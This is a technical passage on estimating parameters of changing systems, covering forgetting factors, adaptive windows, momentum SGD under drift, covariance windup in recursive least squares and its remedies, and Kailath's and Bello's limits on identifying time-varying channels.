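Scoring the estimators on the same data makes them easier to compare, because most of the noise cancels. With σ = 1 and drift of 0.01, a memory of 100 gives a mean-square prediction error of 1.01 and a memory of 10 gives 1.05. Detecting that difference takes about 500 readings if both estimators are scored on the same ones, and about 10,000 if each is scored on separate readings.

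In *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) applied the idea to French electricity demand. They trained seven forecasting models on data from 2012 to 2018 and then left them fixed. Sixteen copies of RLS learned how to combine and correct the seven forecasts. Fifteen had memories spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 20 to 5,000 days, and one had unlimited memory. The final forecast was a weighted average of the seven raw forecasts and the sixteen corrected ones. A forecast's score rose if giving it more weight would have brought the average closer to actual demand. A higher score gave a forecast more weight, and a negative total gave it none.

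The test covered 746 days from January 2019 to January 2021, including the first COVID-19 lockdown, when demand dropped within days. The method had no information about the lockdown dates. Its typical error was 34.7% lower than that of the same weighting scheme applied to the seven raw forecasts alone. The raw forecasts came from models fixed before 2019, so that figure measures the benefit of adapting at all. Wang and colleagues also report that the method beat comparable adaptive filters.

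The theorem bounds the extra squared error from any one memory by the sum of two terms, one proportional to the number of readings divided by the memory and the other to the memory times the total movement of the best coefficients. Because the best memory depends on that unknown movement, the method runs every memory in the range. Its total error is within a constant factor of the best trade-off in the range, plus an overhead that grows as the square root of the number of readings.

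### Letting the data choose the window

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives a rule that chooses the window without estimating the drift. The window starts at one reading. At each step, the rule compares the estimate from the current window of r readings with the estimate from the last 2r. If the two differ by no more than four times the statistical error expected from r readings, the window doubles. Otherwise the rule stops and keeps r. When the two estimates are that close, doubling the window does not raise the upper limit on the error used in the proof, although the error itself can rise.

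For example, suppose σ = 1, so that r readings have a statistical error of 1/√r, and the parameter jumped from 0 to 1 exactly 100 readings ago. Ignoring noise, the average is 1 for a window of 64 readings and 0.78 for 128. The difference of 0.22 is below the limit of 0.5, so the window doubles to 128. The average for 256 readings is 0.39, and the difference of 0.39 exceeds the new limit of 0.35. The rule therefore stops at 128, with 28 readings from before the jump still in the window. The typical error is about 0.24, against 0.125 for a window of 64. A user who knew when the jump happened would have used 100 readings and had an error of 0.1.

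Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the error stays within a constant factor of the best error any window could guarantee, but their proof multiplies the statistical error by 21. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales, but in any particular case the error could be substantially larger than that best guarantee.

*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests adaptive training windows against fixed ones by forecasting the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. Its procedure chooses the type of model and the training window together by comparing candidates in pairs on recent data, and it also chooses how much recent data to use for each comparison. The forecasts had 4.9% less squared error than a forecast of zero, a reduction 14% larger than the best fixed window achieved. In the 1990 recession the reduction was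 2.7%, against 0.9% for the shortest fixed window, while the medium and long windows did worse than a forecast of zero. In 2008 it was 4.1%, only slightly better than the 3.9% for the best long window. A model with fewer parameters can use a shorter memory. During all three recessions in the data, a linear model trained on 64 months beat a random forest (a much more flexible model) trained on the full history in over half of the industries.

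*Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) studies repeated choices among options whose payoffs drift up and down with an unknown period. A long fixed window prevented switches to the wrong option but was slow to detect when the best option really changed. A short fixed window detected changes quickly but did not reliably prevent wrong switches. A window that doubled in length, which did not require the period to be known, detected real changes 27% faster on average than the long one.

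*RLS Framework with Segmentation of the Forgetting Profile and Low Rank Updates* (Stotsky, 2025) describes an estimator that forgets at two speeds. It reduces the weight of recent readings quickly to stay responsive, and that of older readings slowly to keep the calculation stable when recent inputs vary too little.

### Following a trend

Every method so far adjusts how quickly old data lose their influence. If the parameter moves steadily, it helps more to estimate its velocity, v, the change per step. The prediction for the next reading is then θ̂ + v̂, and the update is

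ε(t) = y(t) − θ̂(t−1) − v̂(t−1)

θ̂(t) = θ̂(t−1) + v̂(t−1) + (1−λ²)ε(t)

v̂(t) = v̂(t−1) + (1−λ)²ε(t)

With these gains the filter fits a straight line to all past readings, weighted by λᵏ as in exponential forgetting.

Like a line fitted to a fixed number of recent readings, the filter has no steady lag on a ramp. Without noise, a constant nonzero prediction error would make the last equation keep changing v̂, which would in turn change the error. The error can therefore settle only at zero, where v̂ equals the slope and θ̂ equals the parameter.

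Estimating v as well as θ adds noise. For λ near 1, the noise variance of θ̂ is about 1.25(1−λ)σ², compared with 0.5(1−λ)σ² for the ordinary filter, so the typical noise error is about 1.6 times as large.

This exchange works well for the warming valve. The ordinary filter lags by 0.09 bar with a memory of 100 readings, and even with its best memory of nine readings its typical error is 0.014 bar. The trend filter's typical error is about 0.006 bar with a memory of 100. If the controller acts ten seconds after the last reading, the trend filter can extrapolate, and its error rises only to about 0.008 bar. An estimate without a velocity would miss another 0.09 bar of change in that time.

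On a random walk, whose steps are independent, the trend filter's velocity estimate is pure noise. At the ordinary filter's best memory, the trend filter's mean-square error is 50% higher than the ordinary filter's. Making the trend filter's memory about 2.2 times as long reduces the excess to 12%. After a jump, the trend filter overshoots, and two memory lengths later its estimate is past the new value by 14% of the jump. If the velocity itself drifts, the user of a Kalman filter also has to guess the velocity's drift variance.

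### Momentum

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method for training neural networks, corrects its parameters a little after each new sample. LMS is its simplest case. Many people add momentum, which repeats a fraction β of the previous movement at each step. For one parameter that gives

θ̂(t) = θ̂(t−1) + μ(y(t) − θ̂(t−1)) + β(θ̂(t−1) − θ̂(t−2))

The last term does not remove the lag, even though it looks like a velocity estimate. On a ramp of d per step, the estimate must also move by d per step, so d = μ·(error) + βd, and the error settles at (1−β)d/μ. Plain SGD with the larger gain μ/(1−β) has the same prediction error. For small gains it also has the same noise, so adding momentum is mostly equivalent to shortening the memory.

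Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) prove in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* that momentum can make tracking worse. Their theorems cover smooth problems with a single moving optimum and a constant β. The step size μ must stay below a limit that shrinks as (1−β)², so when β is close to 1, even the effective gain, μ/(1−β), must be small. The estimate then lags after every change, at any step size within the limit, for a time that grows at least in proportion to 1/(1−β). The lag is longer when the problem is much steeper in some directions than in others.

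They also ran simulations with 100 parameters whose optimum followed a random walk with steps of length 0.01, and averaged the results over 20 runs of 5,000 steps each. With a step size of 0.1, β = 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.8, the squared tracking error was 4.3 for plain SGD and 41 for heavy-ball, the standard form of momentum. Much of that gap arose because momentum made the effective step size ten times as large.

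Other cases in the same experiment show the equivalence. With a noise variance of 0.1, heavy-ball with β = 0.9 and a step size of 0.01 had an error of 0.50, and plain SGD with a step size of 0.1 had an error of 0.53. Momentum did have a lower error in some comparisons at the smallest step size. With β = 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, its error was 0.34, compared with 1.04 for plain SGD, but raising plain SGD's step size to 0.05 reduced its error to 0.29.

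A follow-up paper, *Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), studies Adam, the standard optimiser for large neural networks. Adam averages past gradients, as momentum does, and also scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so it has two memories to set. On four simulated problems, Adam tracked better than plain SGD when the target moved slowly and the noise was high, but worse when the target moved fast and the noise was low.

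## Covariance windup

Choosing the right memory length is not enough if the inputs stop varying. A forgetting factor discards old readings, which works when new ones replace the lost information, but readings taken at a constant input replace only part of it.

In RLS with a forgetting factor λ, the covariance matrix P follows

P(t)⁻¹ = λP(t−1)⁻¹ + φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ

The last term adds nothing in a direction about which the regressor φ carries no information. There, P⁻¹ is multiplied by λ at each step, so P grows by a factor of 1/λ. With λ = 0.95, P doubles every 13.5 steps and is 169 times as large after 100 steps. With λ = 0.99, it doubles every 69 steps and is only 2.7 times as large after 100 steps, but about 23,000 times as large after 1,000. This growth is called covariance windup, and a longer memory delays it but does not prevent it.

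### How far one reading can throw the estimate

We can describe the hydraulic valve by its pressure at u = 0.5 and its slope k, which together determine the offset b. With λ = 0.95 and the input alternating between 0.4 and 0.6, the entry of P for the pressure settles at 0.05 and the entry for the slope at 5. If the input then stays at 0.5, every reading still measures the pressure there, so the pressure entry remains at 0.05. The readings carry no information about the slope, and after 100 of them the slope entry has grown to 845.

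Suppose the input then moves by a small amount d. The next reading changes the slope estimate by the prediction error times

Pd / (1 + Pd²)

where P stands for the slope entry alone. This gain is largest at d = 1/√P, where it equals √P/2. For that worst case, the table shows how much error a single reading with typical noise of 0.05 bar adds to the slope estimate. The true slope is 70.

| Readings at constant input | Slope entry of P | Worst input change d | Error added to the slope |
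|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 845 | 0.034 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 143,000 | 0.0026 | 9 |
| 300 | 24 million | 0.0002 | 120 |

Small input changes distort the slope estimate most. When the input moves by 0.1, the pressure changes by 7 bar, and noise of 0.05 bar hardly matters. When the input moves by 0.0002, the pressure changes by 0.014 bar, so nearly all of the prediction error is noise, and the large gain turns that noise into a change in the estimated slope.

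Real inputs always jitter a little, which limits the growth of P, but the limit may be too high to help. For example, if the input jitters by 0.0002 around 0.5, the slope estimate ends up with a typical error of about 40.

Windup can ruin an estimate even without noise. Goel and colleagues fitted ten parameters to a noise-free simulated system, with λ set to 0.999. The input was a sum of three sine waves, which excites only six directions. As P grew in the other four, rounding errors made the estimates diverge.

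### Bursts

When a controller uses the estimate, windup can repeat in a cycle. Good control keeps the output near its target and the input nearly constant, so the data carry little information and P grows. Eventually a small disturbance throws the estimate far off, the controller acts on the wrong parameters, and the output swings away from the target, which engineers call a burst. The swing makes the input vary strongly, and because P is still large, the estimate recovers within a few readings. Once control is good again, the data carry little information and P starts to grow.

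After 300 quiet readings, for example, the estimated slope of the valve can be −50 instead of 70. To raise the pressure, a controller would then lower the input. Once the input is 0.1 away from its usual value, a single reading brings the slope estimate back to within about 0.5 of the true value.

Reports of bursts go back to 1977, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021). Bursts occur when disturbances are present and excitation is not persistent. Persistent excitation makes the system robust if it is strong enough relative to the disturbances. Bursts can also occur without forgetting. Lazar (2026), in *Adaptive Koopman Predictive Control without Persistent Excitation via Matrix Normal Invariant Priors*, lists parameter drift and bursting as older consequences of quiet data, and growth of P as a further consequence when forgetting is used. With a constant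 gain, small disturbances can slowly push the estimate along directions that the data do not determine, until the controller built on it becomes unstable. Limiting P slows this drift but does not prevent it.

*Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk of windup in robots that hover or cruise steadily. Its models predict a robot's motion from many functions of its current state. Some of these functions are nearly duplicates, so certain parameter directions stay unexcited even during vigorous manoeuvres. Adding parameters can therefore cause windup even in a system that moves a great deal.

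A seller who keeps one price for a year and re-estimates demand with a forgetting factor faces the same problem. If a small price cut happens to fall in a good week, the method attributes most of the extra sales to the cut, and the seller may then cut the price much further.

### When P stays bounded

Goel and colleagues give the exact condition. If the regressors are persistently exciting, with window length N and minimum information α, then from step N+1 onwards

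P(t)⁻¹ ≥ λᴺ(1−λ)α / (1−λᴺ⁺¹) · I

and no eigenvalue of P (its size along one of its principal directions) can exceed the inverse of that number. The proof uses the fact that a reading's contribution to P⁻¹ shrinks by no more than the factor λ at each step, so a full window always leaves a minimum amount behind.

They also prove the converse, that the regressors must be persistently exciting if P⁻¹ stays between two fixed positive bounds. Forgetting removes a fraction 1−λ of P⁻¹ at every step, and only new readings can replace it. So for bounded regressors and any λ below 1, P stays bounded if and only if excitation is persistent.

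The theorem's upper limit on the eigenvalues of P can be far above their actual values. For the valve alternating between 0.4 and 0.6, the limit is about 130, while the largest eigenvalue is about 6.

| | No forgetting (λ = 1) | Forgetting (λ < 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent excitation | P shrinks to zero | P stays between fixed limits |
| No persistent excitation | P stays bounded, and shrinks to zero in some directions | P grows without limit in some directions |

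Only the top right cell suits a changing system, and staying in it requires varying the inputs, which the controller may have no other reason to do.

Prediction errors are not a reliable sign of windup, because they can go to zero without persistent excitation. Goel and colleagues use a better sign, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P. If that ratio keeps growing, excitation is not persistent.

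### Two quiet spells in a simulation

Stenlund and Gustafsson built their example around the valves between connected tanks. When the tank levels stay at their set points, the flow readings contain almost no information about the valve. Their simplified model was

y = a + b·u + noise

with 200 samples and an input u that varied too little around samples 75 and 175. The true a and b were constant, so any movement in the estimates was error.

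The first filter tested was a Kalman filter that assumed a drift variance of 0.2 per step for both parameters. Such a filter also winds up, but more slowly than RLS, because in an unexcited direction P grows linearly, by 0.2 per step, instead of exponentially. The eigenvalues of P rose in both periods of low excitation. At sample 30, when excitation was good, the estimate was about equally uncertain in all directions. At sample 75, the estimate of a − b was very uncertain and clearly off, while the data still determined a + b.

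They compared this filter with two others. Selective forgetting keeps every eigenvalue of P within a fixed interval, here 0.8 to 1.2. The adaptive Kalman filter has a target P_d for the matrix P, here the identity matrix, and changes the assumed drift at each step to

Q(t) = P_d φφᵀP_d / (R + φᵀP_d φ)

where R is the noise variance. This adds to P exactly what the reading would remove if P were already at its target. The uncertainty therefore grows only in the direction that the current reading measures. The settings gave all three filters about the same uncertainty when excitation was good.

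Both alternatives prevented the blow-up. They behaved much alike, although the eigenvalues converged more smoothly with the adaptive filter.

Stenlund and Gustafsson then changed b, once at sample 30 and once at sample 75. The ordinary Kalman filter tracks at a roughly fixed speed, and its uncertainty rises and falls with the excitation. The other two filters have roughly fixed uncertainty, but their speed varies. They followed the change at sample 30 well and the one at sample 75 slowly. Stenlund and Gustafsson accept this drawback partly because constant uncertainty gives a change detector such as CUSUM a fixed rate of false alarms. The simulation was small, but most of the other remedies have the same drawback.

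### Limits on P

Capping the eigenvalues of P is the most direct remedy. Suppose the valve's input jitters by about 0.01 around 0.5. Ordinary forgetting with λ = 0.95 would let the slope entry of P reach 500, and noise would give the slope estimate a typical error of about 0.8. A cap of 50 reduces that error to about 0.25, but the estimator then takes about 200 readings, instead of 20, to cover 63% of a change in the slope.

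Another option is to rescale P at every step to keep its trace constant, so that no eigenvalue can exceed the trace. But in a long quiet spell, the unexcited direction takes up nearly all of the trace. The entry for the excited direction shrinks roughly as 1/t, as in RLS without forgetting, so the estimator becomes slow to track changes in the direction where its data are good. Gu and colleagues point out that this method puts no lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue.

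They also found that a bounded P does not guarantee good control. Their methods tracked well when the functions in the robot's model were bounded. In one case with unbounded functions, control failed even though the model's prediction error was low.

### Resetting and regularisation

Ordinary forgetting pulls P⁻¹ towards zero, which amounts to assuming that an unmeasured parameter could have any value. Lai and Bernstein, in *Exponential Resetting and Cyclic Resetting Recursive Least Squares*, pull it towards a chosen matrix R∞ instead:

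P(t)⁻¹ = λP(t−1)⁻¹ + (1−λ)R∞ + φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ

If the data stop carrying information, P settles at the inverse of R∞. In *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*, Shin and Lee (2020) propose a regularised method that adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, δI, to P⁻¹ at every step, which is the same rule with R∞ = δI/(1−λ). They prove that for constant parameters without noise, the estimate converges exponentially when excitation is persistent and remains stable when it is not.

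Lai and Bernstein simulated four parameters with λ = 0.9 and noise of variance 1. Two parameters were constant and two followed sine waves with a period of 200 steps. From step 500 to 1,000, the regressors were ten times smaller. With ordinary forgetting, the eigenvalues of P rose above 100 and the estimates became erratic. With resetting, the eigenvalues stayed at or below 1. The two methods performed almost identically when excitation was good.

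With these settings, resetting also slows the estimator. Its response time grows from about 10 steps when excitation is good to about 60 in the quiet stretch. At that speed, its estimate of a sine wave with a period of 200 steps has only about half the wave's amplitude and lags by about a sixth of a period.

Resetting also takes more computation, because the work per step grows with the cube of the number of parameters, compared with the square for ordinary RLS. Lai and Bernstein reduce the work by resetting one direction at a time, in rotation, so each of the n directions winds up for n−1 steps between resets. With four parameters and λ = 0.9, P stays within a factor of 1.4 of its target. With 100 parameters and λ = 0.95, the factor would be about 160.

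Lazar pulls back the estimate as well as P. Between readings the rules are

θ̂ ← θ₀ + ρ(θ̂ − θ₀)

P ← ρ²P + (1−ρ²)Q

where θ₀ is a model fitted in advance, ρ is slightly below 1, and Q is a chosen covariance matrix. P can then never exceed Q, whatever the inputs. Lazar tested this on an academic example, a wheeled robot and a power system, all simulated with little excitation and with changes in the system. It had the lowest overall tracking error of the methods compared.

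The drawback is a permanent offset towards the old model. With ρ = 0.99 and a gain of 0.05, a single parameter's estimate settles a sixth of the way back from its true value to θ₀. Without excitation, it returns all the way to θ₀ and loses everything learned since the model was fitted. The method works well for a system that varies around a known state, but poorly for one that keeps moving away from it.

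### Directional forgetting

Another group of methods discards old information only in directions where new information arrives. Goel and colleagues split P⁻¹ into its principal directions at every step and apply λ only to the directions in which the regressor carries more than a set amount of information. In their ten-parameter example, P stayed bounded and the estimates no longer diverged, but they still did not reach the true values because four directions had no data.

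Shin and Lee note that directional methods generally converge more slowly than ordinary forgetting, and that in some versions P can shrink to zero in certain directions, so the estimator stops tracking there. Even when this does not happen, the estimator keeps information about an unexcited direction at full weight, however old it is. Suppose the valve's slope drops from 70 to 50 during 100 readings at constant input, and the input then starts alternating between 0.4 and 0.6 again. If the slope entry of P has stayed at 5, the slope error shrinks by 5% per reading, and the estimate takes about 58 readings to get within 1 of the new slope. With the wound-up entry of 845, the first reading reduces the error from 20 to about 2.

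P should grow somewhat during a quiet spell, because a parameter that has not been measured for a while may have changed. A Kalman filter with the correct drift variance increases P by the right amount. Exponential forgetting increases it much too fast in a long spell, and directional forgetting does not increase it at all.

Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, put these methods in one equation,

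P(t)⁻¹ = P(t−1)⁻¹ − F(t) + φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ

where the forgetting matrix F is the information that the method discards:

| Method | Forgetting matrix F |
|---|---|
| No forgetting | 0 |
| Exponential forgetting | (1−λ)P⁻¹ |
| Exponential resetting | (1−λ)(P⁻¹ − R∞) |
| One form of directional forgetting | (1−λ)P⁻¹φφᵀP⁻¹ / (φᵀP⁻¹φ) |

For constant parameters without noise, they prove that the estimation error remains stable if F never adds information and the information left after forgetting stays above a fixed minimum. Their theorem also requires persistent excitation to guarantee that the error shrinks to zero. If the parameters drift and the readings are noisy, the theorem bounds the eventual error, again only under persistent excitation. With the other constants fixed, this bound grows roughly as the cube of the length of the window within which every direction receives information. The actual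 error may be far smaller, but the guarantee weakens quickly as informative data become rarer.

### Gates

A gate lets the estimator update only when a test is passed. Gu and colleagues freeze P whenever the prediction error is below a threshold, but continue to correct the parameters. This stops windup in quiet periods if the model predicts well. If noise or a poor model keeps the errors above the threshold, P can still grow without limit, as Lazar points out.

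Testing the regressor for excitation has a different weakness, which is that noise can pass the test. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Identification of Unequal Phase Grid Impedances by Phase-Domain Source Cancellation*, estimate the resistance and inductance of an electricity grid from simulated voltage and current records. Steady operation carries no information about these two parameters, so the estimator has to learn from occasional disturbances. When Zhang and colleagues added noise equal to 1% of each signal, the gate that applies the test opened on 95% and 97% of the samples in the quiet stretches of two records.

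They also tested a stricter gate, which opens only when the less excited of the two directions is well above the expected noise. On a record with constant grid parameters, the errors were:

| Update rule | Error in resistance | Error in inductance |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, constant forgetting | 56% | 65% |
| Simple gate, very fast forgetting after large errors | 113% | 69% |
| Stricter gate, same fast forgetting | 121% | 70% |
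| Stricter gate, slower forgetting and a higher error threshold | 12% | 11% |

The stricter gate helped only when combined with the other two changes. It also relied on a good estimate of the noise. When the noise was correlated from sample to sample, the method captured only 7% of the noise variance, the gate stayed open in quiet stretches, and the error in resistance rose to 83%. On a record in which the grid's parameters changed three times, the method did not settle within 10% of the new values in either noisy run. While the gate is closed, any error in the estimate also goes uncorrected.

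### Probing

All of these remedies leave the input alone. The alternative is to add a small probing signal to the input so that the data stay informative, at the cost of worse control. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, reduce that cost by tying the size of the signal to P. Earlier schemes tied it to tracking and prediction errors, which can be small while the parameters are wrong, so those schemes had to keep a minimum amount of probing. In Oveissi and Goel's rule the size is

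s = s₀(p/p₀)^β

where p is the largest eigenvalue of P, p₀ and s₀ are the starting values, and β lies between 0 and 1. They prove that for a stable system with constant parameters and no measurement noise, the estimate converges to the true values while the probing fades to zero.

The rule was tested on a simulated system with six parameters, whose normal input was a sum of two sine waves, enough to identify only four of them. The estimates converged with constant probing and with fading probing, but not without probing. A larger β makes the probing fade sooner but slows the convergence of the estimates.

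If the parameters keep changing, the probing cannot fade to zero. Their proof does not cover forgetting, but the formula for tracking a random walk gives a rough idea of how much probing is needed. Suppose the valve's slope drifts by √q = 0.01 per reading, the sensor noise is σ, and the probing moves the input by a typical amount s. With the best memory length, the mean-square error of the slope is σ√q/s. At s = 0.01 the typical error is 0.22, and the probing disturbs the pressure by 0.7 bar, 14 times the sensor noise. Halving the error requires probing four times as large, which disturbs the pressure by 2.8 bar.

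Without probing, no way of handling P can supply the missing information. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) proves that, under a method that reuses stored data and with no condition on the excitation, the system's state and the excited part of the estimation error converge exponentially to zero, while the unexcited part does not change. If the parameters drift in that unexcited direction with variance q per step, the variance of the error there also grows by q per step.

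## When no estimator can identify a changing system

Some limits hold for every estimator, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The oldest of them came out of Cold War radio engineering.

In the 1950s, engineers at MIT built a jam-resistant teletype link. The signal reached the receiver along as many as 20 or 30 paths, and copies with different delays interfered with one another. A receiver called Rake estimated the strength of each path and combined them all, which recovered a fourfold loss in protection against jamming. Rake worked badly when the paths changed quickly. In 1957 John Wozencraft, who had worked on Rake, suggested that his student Thomas Kailath study which changing channels could be measured in principle. *Cornerstones of Sampling of Operator Theory* (Walnut, Pfander and Kailath, 2015) recounts the history and the resulting proof.

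### Kailath's condition

A channel turns an input signal x into an output

y(t) = ∫ h(a, t)·x(t − a) da

where h(a, t) is the response at time t to a unit impulse sent a seconds earlier. The values of h are the unknown parameters, and the past inputs are the regressors. Two numbers describe how hard the channel is to follow. The memory L is the longest age a at which h is not zero. The bandwidth B is the total width of the range of frequencies in the coefficients' movement over time. A coefficient that fluctuates at up to 100 cycles per second has B = 200 Hz, because the range runs from −100 to +100. According to the sampling theorem, B evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct such a coefficient's whole path.

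Kailath showed that an estimator can identify every channel with memory L and bandwidth B if BL is at most 1, and argued that no estimator can do so if BL is greater than 1.

Sending a sharp impulse every 1/B seconds is enough to show the first half. If L is at most 1/B, the response to each impulse dies out before the next impulse arrives, so the responses don't overlap in the output. Each response gives one sample of every coefficient, so every coefficient is sampled B times per second, which is the rate the sampling theorem requires.

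The longest spread that Rake's designers expected in a radio channel was 3 ms. With that spread, the responses to impulses 3 ms apart do not overlap, so an estimator can follow the channel as long as B is no more than 1/0.003, or about 333 Hz. If B is 500 Hz, the impulses must come every 2 ms. In the first millisecond after each impulse, the output then mixes the early response to that impulse with the tail of the previous response, so one reading has to determine two unknowns.

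A cleverer input might untangle the mixture, so Kailath counted unknowns for inputs in general. Let the input have bandwidth F and last T seconds. An input of bandwidth F can distinguish coefficients only at ages 1/F apart, which makes FL + 1 coefficients. Each needs about BT + 1 numbers to describe its path. The output lasts T + L seconds and has bandwidth F + B, so it provides (T + L)(F + B) + 1 independent readings. Identification requires at least as many readings as unknowns:

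(T + L)(F + B) + 1 ≥ (FL + 1)(BT + 1)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

BL ≤ 1 / (1 − 1/(FT))

and the right-hand side approaches 1 as the input gets wider or longer.

Rake used signals with a bandwidth of 10 kHz and 30 delays spaced 0.1 ms apart. With B = 100 Hz, one second of signal gives about 10,100 readings for 3,100 unknowns. With B = 500 Hz, it gives 10,500 readings for 15,500 unknowns. Doubling the signal's bandwidth doesn't close this gap, because it reveals finer detail in the response and so nearly doubles the unknowns too. A longer record doesn't help either, because it adds readings and unknowns in the same proportion.

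The same counting argument applies to the linear equation y = φᵀθ + e, where each reading gives one equation. If all n parameters can take unrelated new values every m steps, no estimator can determine them when n is greater than m. The valve's slope and offset, for example, must stay constant for at least two readings.

Kailath's result attracted attention because it agreed with experience with Rake, which had worked poorly on channels with BL above 1. Engineers now call such channels overspread, and those with BL below 1 underspread. Kailath cautioned that the threshold of 1 is only an order of magnitude, since it depends on how one defines the bandwidth of a signal that fades out gradually.

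Most radio channels are far below the limit. *Time-Frequency Foundations of Communications* (Matz, Bölcskei and Hlawatsch, 2013) puts their spread between one millionth and one thousandth, using a measure equal to twice BL. One of its examples, a model of radio waves reflected by the ionosphere, has a delay of 6 ms and a frequency spread of 14.4 Hz, so BL is about 0.09. Underwater sound channels can exceed 1. Delays and frequency shifts are both inversely proportional to the speed of the wave, so their product is inversely proportional to the square of that speed, and sound in water is about 200,000 times slower than light.

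### Bello's condition

Memory and bandwidth describe the worst case in each dimension, and few channels reach both extremes at once. For example, a channel might have a direct path at delays of 0 to 1 ms and one late echo at 19 to 20 ms, both varying with a bandwidth of 200 Hz. Its memory is 20 ms, so BL is 4 and the channel seems impossible to identify. But the coefficients between 1 and 19 ms are all zero, and an estimator that uses this fact has far fewer unknowns to find.

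Bello's generalisation takes account of such gaps. It uses the spreading function, which gives the strength of every combination of delay and frequency shift in the channel. On a plot of delay against frequency shift, this function occupies a region whose area is dimensionless. Bello argued that the area must be at most 1 for the channel to be identifiable. For the channel with the late echo, the area is 2 ms × 200 Hz = 0.4, so the channel is identifiable. Kailath had anticipated this when he noted that one should subtract predictable changes, such as a known frequency shift, before calculating BL, because the region's area mattered more than its distance from the origin.

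A plain impulse train does not work for such channels, because impulses spaced far enough apart to keep their responses from overlapping come too rarely to follow the changes. Walnut and colleagues solve this by giving the impulses different heights in a repeating pattern. In their example the region has two patches. One covers delays from 0 to 2/3 with a bandwidth of 1/2, and the other covers delays from 4/3 to 2 with a bandwidth of 1. The patches have a total area of 1, while the surrounding rectangle has area 2. The impulses come every 2/3 of a time unit, with heights cycling through 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. Their responses overlap, but each overlap mixes the coefficients in different proportions. One cycle therefore gives three equations for three unknowns, one unknown for each cell of area 1/3 in the region.

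In general, P different heights give P equations, and the region may occupy at most P cells of area 1/P. The equations must also be independent. Malikiosis proved that suitable heights exist for every P, and almost any choice works.

Kailath and Bello had both approximated the channel by a finite list of numbers. They had also treated signals as limited in both time and frequency, which is never exactly true. Kozek and Pfander later gave a rigorous proof for rectangular regions, and Pfander and Walnut for regions of any shape. Their definition of identification also requires stability. There must be an input x and a positive number α such that for any two channels H₁ and H₂ in the class

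‖H₁x − H₂x‖ ≥ α‖H₁ − H₂‖

In words, channels that differ noticeably must produce outputs that differ noticeably. If the area exceeds 1, no input meets this condition for any α above zero. For every input, some clearly different channels give nearly identical outputs, so a tiny error in the readings can cause a huge error in the estimate.

All these proofs assume that the region is known beforehand, but it often isn't, because it depends on where the reflecting objects are and how they move. *Identification of Sparse Linear Operators* (Heckel and Bölcskei, 2018) shows that when the region is unknown, the largest area at which every channel can be identified is 1/2. The estimator must distinguish between any two possible channels, and if their regions don't overlap, their difference can cover twice the area of either. That doubled area must be at most 1. Almost all channels can still be identified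 if the area is below 1, and Heckel and Bölcskei give algorithms that recover them even when the area is unknown.

### What the threshold leaves out

These theorems apply to noiseless readings. Noise makes identification harder well before BL reaches 1, because at the threshold there is only one reading per unknown and nothing to average. Rake's designers could average over several 3 ms intervals because their channel stayed roughly constant for more than 22 ms. Averaging seven intervals reduces the noise error by a factor of about 2.6.

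The experimenter can also choose any input, including arbitrarily sharp impulses. Ordinary inputs, which may not be persistently exciting, provide less information about the system. The reconstruction uses readings from before and after the moment of interest, but a controller has only the earlier ones.

Other assumptions make the threshold stricter than it needs to be in practice. They allow any pattern of change within the allowed region and let the coefficients move independently. If all 30 of Rake's coefficients rose and fell in proportion to one common factor, and those proportions were known, the estimator would have to find only B numbers per second instead of 30B. An estimator built on a good theory of why a system changes can therefore track it far beyond BL = 1.

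The theorem does not cover the random walk either, because a random walk has no highest frequency and therefore no finite B. For such a system, the useful limits are on the size of the error, not on whether identification is possible.

### Accuracy takes time

The control theorist George Zames held that "Acquiring information takes time", a thesis that Raginsky (2010) lists in *Divergence-Based Characterization of Fundamental Limitations of Adaptive Dynamical Systems*. Zames, Lin and Wang (1994) made the idea precise in *Fast identification n-widths and uncertainty principles for LTI and slowly varying systems*. The best accuracy an observer can guarantee depends on how long the observation lasts, and the time needed for a given accuracy depends on how many different systems seemed possible at the start. An observer cannot accurately identify a system that changes, but the remaining uncertainty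 stays bounded if the change is slow.

Lin's 1993 thesis, *Fast Identification for Robust Adaptive Control*, gives the full argument. Suppose an observer knows only that an input τ steps old enters the output with a coefficient between −0.5^τ and +0.5^τ. The uncertainty, defined as the largest possible sum of the coefficients' absolute values, is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If the system is fixed, the observer can apply a single impulse and read off one coefficient per step. After m readings, only the coefficients from age m onwards are unknown, and the uncertainty has fallen to 2 × 0.5^m.

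The system has more than 2n − 1 coefficients, so any 2n − 1 consecutive readings give too few equations to determine them. For any input, some change in the coefficients would therefore leave all those readings exactly the same. A changing system could make this change gradually over n steps and reverse it over the next n. At each step, the output would shift by a fraction of the full change's effect, which is zero, so the readings would match those of a system that never changed. No estimator can detect this change, even with noiseless readings of the whole past and future.

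The detour has to respect whatever limit exists on the system's speed. In the example, the numbers are:

| Readings in the window (2n − 1) | Size of the hidden change | Speed needed, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

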